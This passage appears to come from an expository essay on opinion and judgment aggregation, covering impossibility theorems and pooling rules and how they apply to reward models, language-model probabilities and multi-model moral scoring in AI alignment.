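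Averaging causes no such trouble when D is itself a weighted average, but taking medians still can. One of the main scores in DLawBench is the average of two others, one for handling the facts and one for the legal issues. Suppose three judges give these two parts the scores (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). If the panel takes the median for each part first, both medians are 0.6, so the overall score is 0.6. If each judge averages the two parts first, the judges' overall scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the median is 0.4.

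### Turning probabilities back into verdicts

A group that is happy with its averages may still have to give yes/no answers. If it accepts whatever has a probability above one half, the original raters' averages of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 reproduce the contradiction the raters started with.

A better cut-off would not solve the problem in general. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, consider every rule that turns a set of probabilities into yes/no beliefs, and ask for four things:

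- Universal domain: the rule works for all coherent probabilities.
- Consistency and completeness: the resulting beliefs never contradict one another, and they include either each proposition or its negation.
- Propositionwise independence: whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on the probability of that proposition.
- Certainty preservation: if every probability is already 0 or 1, the beliefs match them.

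They prove that no rule meets all four conditions when the set of propositions includes the negation of each member and the conjunction of any two, and more than one proposition (not counting negations) could be either true or false.

To prove this, suppose such a rule existed. A group could work out what share of its members accepts each proposition, treat those shares as probabilities, and apply the rule. The group would then have a way to combine yes/no judgments that handles each proposition separately, respects full agreement, never produces a contradiction and treats all members alike. But the version of Arrow's theorem for yes/no judgments shows that only dictatorships meet the first three conditions, and dictatorships don't treat members alike, so the rule can't exist.

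The raters' own agenda of A, B, C and their negations is small enough for a rule to meet the conditions, but only one that Dietrich and List call fairly "degenerate". The rule accepts each of A, B and C only if its probability is 1, and otherwise accepts its negation. A group that was 99% sure an answer was safe would have to declare it unsafe. If the group replaces C with E, the proposition that the answer is either both safe and accurate or neither, no rule meets the conditions.

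These results start from a single set of probabilities. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, study rules that go directly from many people's probabilities to the group's yes/no beliefs. All their results assume that the rule works for any opinions, judges each proposition separately and respects unanimous certainty. Whether a result applies depends on chains of inference within the agenda. With A, B and E, for instance, A and E together imply B, and B and not-E together imply not-A, so a chain leads from A to its own negation. With A, B and C, no chain leads from not-A back to A. Their conditions have these consequences for a group of at least three:

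| Further requirement | Rules that remain | Applies to A, B, C | Applies to A, B, E | Applies to A, B, C and "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group accepts whatever follows from its beliefs | Oligarchies: accept what everyone in a fixed subgroup is certain of | No | No | Yes |
| The same, and everyone counts equally | Accept only what everyone is certain of | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs are consistent and complete | None | No | Yes | Yes |

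Adding the proposition "the answer is safe or accurate" is therefore enough to make all three results apply. Even appointing a dictator doesn't avoid the result in the last row, because the group would still have to turn the dictator's probabilities into yes/no beliefs.

### How much a group must give up

A group that is willing to leave some questions open can avoid contradictions by setting a high enough cut-off. Let k be the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. Dietrich and List show that a group never contradicts itself if it accepts only propositions with a probability above (k − 1)/k. For A, B and C, the largest such set is A, B and not-C, so k is 3 and the cut-off is 2/3.

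The original raters' averages for A, B and not-C are exactly 2/3, which does not exceed the cut-off, so the group accepts none of them. If A and B had probabilities of 0.8 and C had 0.64, the group would accept that the answer is safe and accurate but take no view on whether to give it. The cut-off rises with the number of premises, reaching 10/11, or about 0.91, if an answer has to pass ten separate checks. In a lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win, even a probability of 0.999999 that a given ticket will lose is not enough for the group to accept that it will lose.

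Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, let whoever sets the agenda choose a different cut-off for each proposition. If a proposition and its negation share a cut-off, it must be above one half. They note that the resulting judgments may be incomplete, and that logical connections between propositions should limit the choice of cut-offs. Since C implies A, the cut-off for C should be at least as high as the one for A. Otherwise, a group that gave both a probability of 0.65 could accept C at a cut-off of 0.6 but not A at a cut-off of 0.7.

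Dietrich and List would rather give up propositionwise independence, or else the requirement to accept everything that follows from one's beliefs. One option is to apply a cut-off only to the premises and derive the rest. But if three premises each have a probability of 2/3 and can't all be true, this method can accept their conjunction, which has a probability of zero. Another option is to choose the consistent set of beliefs with the smallest total difference from the probabilities across propositions. For the original raters, this produces a three-way tie between their own opinions, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the assistant answers.

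Dropping propositionwise independence is also easier for one person than for a group. Dietrich and List point out that it exposes a voting rule to strategic voting, since people can misreport their view on one proposition to influence the result on another. A single person forming beliefs presumably has no such problem, they note. A panel that pools its members' reports and then turns the result into verdicts does, because its members can misreport too.

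### Acting without verdicts

Perhaps a group never needs yes/no beliefs. Dietrich and List mention "extreme Bayesians", who hold that beliefs always come in degrees. An agent with only degrees of belief could choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

This works for the original raters, whose average probabilities are 1/3 each that an answer is both safe and accurate, only safe, or only accurate. Suppose these outcomes are worth 1, −0.2 and −2 respectively, and silence is worth 0. Answering then has an expected value of −0.4, so the assistant stays silent. If an accurate but unsafe answer were worth −0.5 instead, the expected value would be 0.1 and the assistant would answer. Either way, it doesn't have to decide whether A or B is true.

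But expected value determines what the assistant should do, not what it should assert. Wang and Kim give the example of a jury, whose verdict has to guide action and so is better expressed in yes/no terms. Written principles and refusals are also yes/no statements. A group can sometimes report a probability such as two in three instead, but a defendant is either liable or not.

The choice between 0.09 and 0.25 also remains. Suppose a safe and accurate answer is worth 5 and any other answer is worth −1. Raters 2 and 3 in the table of graded opinions would each calculate an expected value of −0.46 and stay silent. If the group averages A and B and multiplies the averages, C is 0.25, the expected value is 0.5, and the assistant gives an answer that neither rater wanted. Linear pooling can't produce this result when people share the same values, because the group's expected value for any action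 is then the weighted average of its members' expected values. This is a strong reason to prefer 0.09 when the group only has to decide whether to answer.

The guarantee disappears when people also disagree about values. Suppose two raters judge whether the assistant should write an essay in favour of a new tax. The first supports the tax and is 90% sure that the essay would win people over. The second opposes it and is 90% sure that the essay would backfire. Each values the result they want at 1 and the opposite at −1, and subtracts 0.1 for the effort of writing. Each gives the essay an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both want the assistant to write it. If the group averages their probabilities and their values separately, it treats the essay as equally likely to win people over or backfire, and values both results at 0. Subtracting 0.1 for effort leaves an expected value of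 −0.1, so the group rejects an essay that both members wanted.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes impossibility results of this kind as well known. They arise when theorists extend John Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's preferences to people who differ in both beliefs and values. The paper follows earlier advice to pool beliefs first and then combine preferences. In the tax example, that means overruling a unanimous preference. This may be the right decision, since the raters agree only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about the tax. Averaging their expected values directly instead would respect their shared preference, but the group's choices would then generally not follow from any single set of probabilities and values.

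## Whether reward models and language models fit the theory

AI developers rarely ask raters for probabilities. They usually show a rater two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, states as a logistic function of the difference in scores. The chance that a rater prefers x to y is

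P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

A reward model therefore contains graded opinions about comparisons, which Dietrich and List offer as a way around Arrow's theorem. Nobody seems to have applied their theorems to reward models, so the claims below about pooling scores rest on plain algebra rather than a published result.

### Averaging scores

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that x beats y are e^(r(x) − r(y)). Averaging two raters' scores therefore averages their log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one rater prefers x with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.4, their odds are 9 and 2/3. The geometric mean is about 2.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, gives 0.65.

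The theorem that only linear pooling works doesn't cover score averaging. Dietrich and List require a pooling rule to accept every coherent set of opinions, and score averaging accepts only those that fit Bradley–Terry. For those opinions, the pooled chance for each comparison depends only on the raters' chances for that comparison. The results are always coherent, because Bradley–Terry chances can be produced by adding independent random noise of a certain shape to every score and ranking the answers by the totals.

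Outside that range, taking the geometric mean of raters' odds can produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose one rater assigns probability 0.9 to "x above y", 0.9 to "y above z" and 0.2 to "z above x", while another assigns 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Each rater's probabilities add up to 2, the maximum for coherent probabilities around a cycle of three. Taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting back to probabilities gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 2.1.

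Most developers combine all the raters' choices and fit a single reward model, rather than one per rater. If the two raters above supply equally many choices between x and y, 65% of the choices favour x, and the fitted scores reproduce 0.65. So the usual procedure starts with linear pooling, then fits scores that come as close as possible to the averages.

The two procedures can pick different winners. In an example from Vojnović, one agent with a weight of 1/4 scores the first answer 6 points above the second. Two others, each with a weight of 3/8, score the second answer 1 point above the first. The weighted scores favour the first answer by 1.5 to 0.75. Linear pooling of the agents' probabilities gives the first answer only 0.45, so the second wins. This happens because an agent's probability for an answer cannot exceed 1, however large the difference in its scores.

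A gap of 6 points means that the first agent picks the first answer 99.8% of the time. It doesn't mean that the stakes are high, since someone who always chooses the answer with British spelling would produce a large gap too. If the aim is to give raters an equal say, that is a reason to pool the probabilities rather than the scores, so that the first agent's strong score counts for less.

### From scores to behaviour

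The developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result is a *policy*, a probability distribution π over answers, of the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

If each policy πᵢ is ideal for one rater's reward, and all use the same reference model and the same β, then the ideal policy for a weighted average of the rewards is π₁^w₁ · … · πₙ^wₙ, rescaled to sum to 1. This is geometric pooling, with answers as the possible worlds. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) uses this identity to combine models without retraining them. *PoEM* (2026) also uses it, but warns that real trained models may not reach the ideal policy.

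Adding the rewards instead of averaging them gives multiplicative pooling, with the reference model as the shared prior. Dietrich and List choose between the two rules according to whether people's evidence is shared or private. But adding n rewards is the same as averaging them and dividing the penalty weight β by n, so a developer who adjusts β to make the answers read well is also choosing between the rules, for a reason unrelated to whether the evidence is shared.

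### Disagreement that one score can't hold

A reward model that gives each option a single score r can't reproduce the averages of the three raters whose rankings form a cycle, which are 2/3 each for "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x". The differences r(x) − r(y), r(y) − r(z) and r(z) − r(x) add up to zero, so the model can't give all three comparisons a probability above one half. The best fit gives x, y and z equal scores, the same result as training on raters who chose by tossing a coin.

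*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves disagreement among raters by training several reward functions and giving each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. Three equally weighted functions, one for each ranking in the cycle, achieve this exactly. In the theory's terms, the set averages yes/no judgments linearly, and the result may be a fraction.

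The number of functions needed doesn't grow with the number of raters. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would be enough to keep it to 0.01. Finding a set with no error is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a table of pairwise shares could come from any mixture of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as the number of answers grows. For three answers, it is enough to check that the shares around the cycle add up to between 1 and 2.

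They tested a practical method on four datasets, with between 3,217 and 263,256 comparisons each. Three contained human ratings and the fourth used scores from models. The average majority ranged from 63% to 84%. For each dataset, they started from the language model Llama-3-8B and trained eight reward models in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On prompts not used in training, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six.

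That comparison slightly favors the method because it treats a single reward function as simply picking one of two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single function can also represent a 63% majority. The case for several functions is clearest when no set of scores can reproduce the shares, as in the cycle. Even if the method matches the shares for every pair, it can't recover how many raters would put a given answer first among many, because different mixtures of rankings can produce identical pairwise shares.

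### Probabilities of strings

A language model's own probabilities are probabilities of strings of text, although they look like an even closer match to the theory. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 as the next word, that is the probability that it writes "yes", which may differ from its probability that the answer is yes.

The difference matters when someone pools policies geometrically. Suppose two models each refuse a request half the time and give the same helpful answer otherwise. The first model refuses in one wording with probability 0.49 and in another with probability 0.01, and the second model has these two probabilities reversed. The geometric averages are 0.5 for the answer and 0.07 for each refusal, so after rescaling the pooled model refuses only 22% of the time, whereas linear pooling keeps the refusal rate at 50%.

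One could instead ask a model directly how probable a proposition is. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether such answers are coherent. For 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, they asked in separate questions whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1. They got probabilities from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways, by reading off the probability of its first word and by asking it to state a probability. They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

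| | Average miss from 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |

The two ways of questioning Qwen produced errors in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence comes from how one extracts the probability. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and they cite other work in which GPT-5 passed the same kind of test almost perfectly. So incoherence is a fault of particular models and methods, not a permanent obstacle to pooling. Opinions still need to be checked for coherence before pooling, since linear pooling preserves coherence only if the original opinions were coherent. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a model that gave every label a probability of 1/3 would pass every coherence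 check but be uninformative.

### Models as coalitions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) apply opinion pooling inside a single model. They treat a network as a group of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and ask when every subagent gains from joining the group. Their key assumption is that a subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They justify this by noting that training rewards language models for giving high log-probability to the text they see.

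Under this assumption, linear pooling can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. Lee and colleagues compare it to choosing a dictator at random. Geometric pooling can make every subagent better off, but only when there are three or more outcomes. For example, suppose two subagents assign three outcomes the probabilities (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.90, 0.09). Geometric pooling gives about (0.03, 0.94, 0.03), which raises each subagent's expected welfare from −0.36 to −0.32. Linear pooling gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which lowers both to −0.45.

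In the example, both subagents gain because the pooled distribution puts more weight on their shared favourite. But either could do better alone by choosing that favourite every time, which would give it a welfare of −0.11. It is odd to say a distribution is what an agent wants when the agent would prefer a different one.

The formula for trained policies also gives reason to doubt that log-probability measures value. In that formula, the log-probability of an answer is the reward divided by β, plus the log-probability under the reference model, plus a constant, so an answer can be improbable because raters dislike it or simply because its wording is unusual. Lee and colleagues' results about log-probabilities are mathematically sound, but they support geometric pooling of *values* only if log-probability measures value.

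### Pooling moral scores from several models

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools explicit moral judgments. Language models scored how acceptable the behaviour was in 42,501 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, on a scale from 0 to 1, under five approaches: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (overall consequences) and common sense. The first group of models was Llama-2-13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and a second group added Moonshot.

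The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden yes/no answer under each approach. It estimates how each model tends to score when the answer is yes and when it is no, then multiplies the likelihoods of all the scores. This is close to multiplicative pooling, and it treats each model's score as separate evidence. For example, when the hidden answer is yes, the four models' estimated average scores are 0.66, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.53. Their mean is only 0.58, but with an even prior the method turns them into a probability of about 0.99. That probability is far too high if the models learned their moral views from much the same text.

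Weighting by reliability protects against noise. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, plain averaging produced a consensus that agreed with the fake model more than with any real one. The consensus from their own reliability-weighted method barely changed.

They also turned the scores into verdicts and measured each model's agreement with the group on a scale up to 100 (the F1 score). Llama-2-13B scored only 38 on deontology and 42 on utilitarianism. After they adjusted its internal representation of those two terms to fit the consensus, it scored 59 and 50. The gains were about 6 points each with Moonshot in the group, and the adjustment reduced agreement in a group of only Llama models.

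These numbers measure only agreement with the group. Yuan and colleagues accept this, writing that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and that they seek "coherence over correctness". Their formula fits that aim poorly because it treats a dissenting model like an instrument that reads backwards and needs correcting. If a model consistently held the opposite moral view from the rest, the method would associate its high scores with "unacceptable" and count its approval as evidence against an act.

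### Whether values have a truth to be probable about

The arguments about shared and private evidence apply unchanged when raters judge facts, such as whether an answer is accurate. They also apply to moral questions if there are moral truths that some raters are better at finding, although nobody has known moral answers to test raters against. Vojnović holds that preferences have "no ground truth" to estimate. If so, there is nothing for raters to have evidence about, and the main arguments for geometric and multiplicative pooling no longer apply.

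This is less of a problem for linear pooling, because 2/3 can mean that two in three raters prefer x. Halpern and colleagues use the numbers this way. These shares don't depend on there being a moral truth, and they are coherent as long as each rater's ranking is consistent. But knowing what share of raters prefer x doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

Written principles make this problem harder to avoid. Vojnović contrasts training on human ratings, where fitting the reward model reconciles people's preferences, with Constitutional AI, which evaluates a model's behaviour against written principles. In Constitutional AI, the wording of the principles reconciles the preferences instead. If drafters vote on the text sentence by sentence, they are again making yes/no judgments, and the document can contradict itself as the three original raters' majority verdicts did. Softer wording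 such as "usually" avoids the contradiction by leaving the decision to the model that applies the text.

An assistant could make refusal a matter of degree by refusing two times out of three, but a persistent user would still almost certainly get an answer. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 98% chance of getting the answer at least once. This is a good reason to settle dangerous requests with a firm rule. Halpern and colleagues also doubt that an assistant should mirror the spread of opinion on highly contested issues. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer there, but warn that too many refusals make a system less useful.

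### Beliefs hidden inside ratings

Even a rating that looks like a pure value judgment usually depends on beliefs. The two raters of the tax essay had opposite beliefs about whether it would win people over (0.9 and 0.1) and opposite values (+1 and −1), yet both wanted it written. If we ignore the small effort of writing it, each rater scores the essay at 0.8. A group that averages their beliefs and values separately scores it at 0, and would prefer an alternative that both raters score at 0.1.

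Unequal weights help only in part. Give the first rater a share μ of the weight on beliefs and λ of the weight on values. The group's score for the essay is then

0.8 · (2λ − 1) · (2μ − 1).

Both raters prefer the essay to any alternative that they both score below 0.8. The group can agree with them every time only if it also scores the essay 0.8, which requires λ and μ to be both 1 or both 0, so that one rater supplies all the beliefs and values. The economist Philippe Mongin proved a general theorem of this kind in 1995. Roughly, if people differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that acts on a single set of probabilities and values can respect all their unanimous preferences only by copying one member.

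A reward model avoids the dictator by never separating beliefs from values. It averages the raters' two scores of 0.8 and ranks the essay first, as both wish. But the average can become outdated when the raters learn more. Suppose new research convinces both that the essay is 90% likely to win people over. The first rater's score stays at 0.8, the second's drops to −0.8, and the average falls to 0. A developer could not predict this from the original scores, because they don't include the raters' beliefs. The developer can collect new ratings whenever the facts change, or ask about beliefs and values separately and accept that the group will sometimes reject what every rater wanted.
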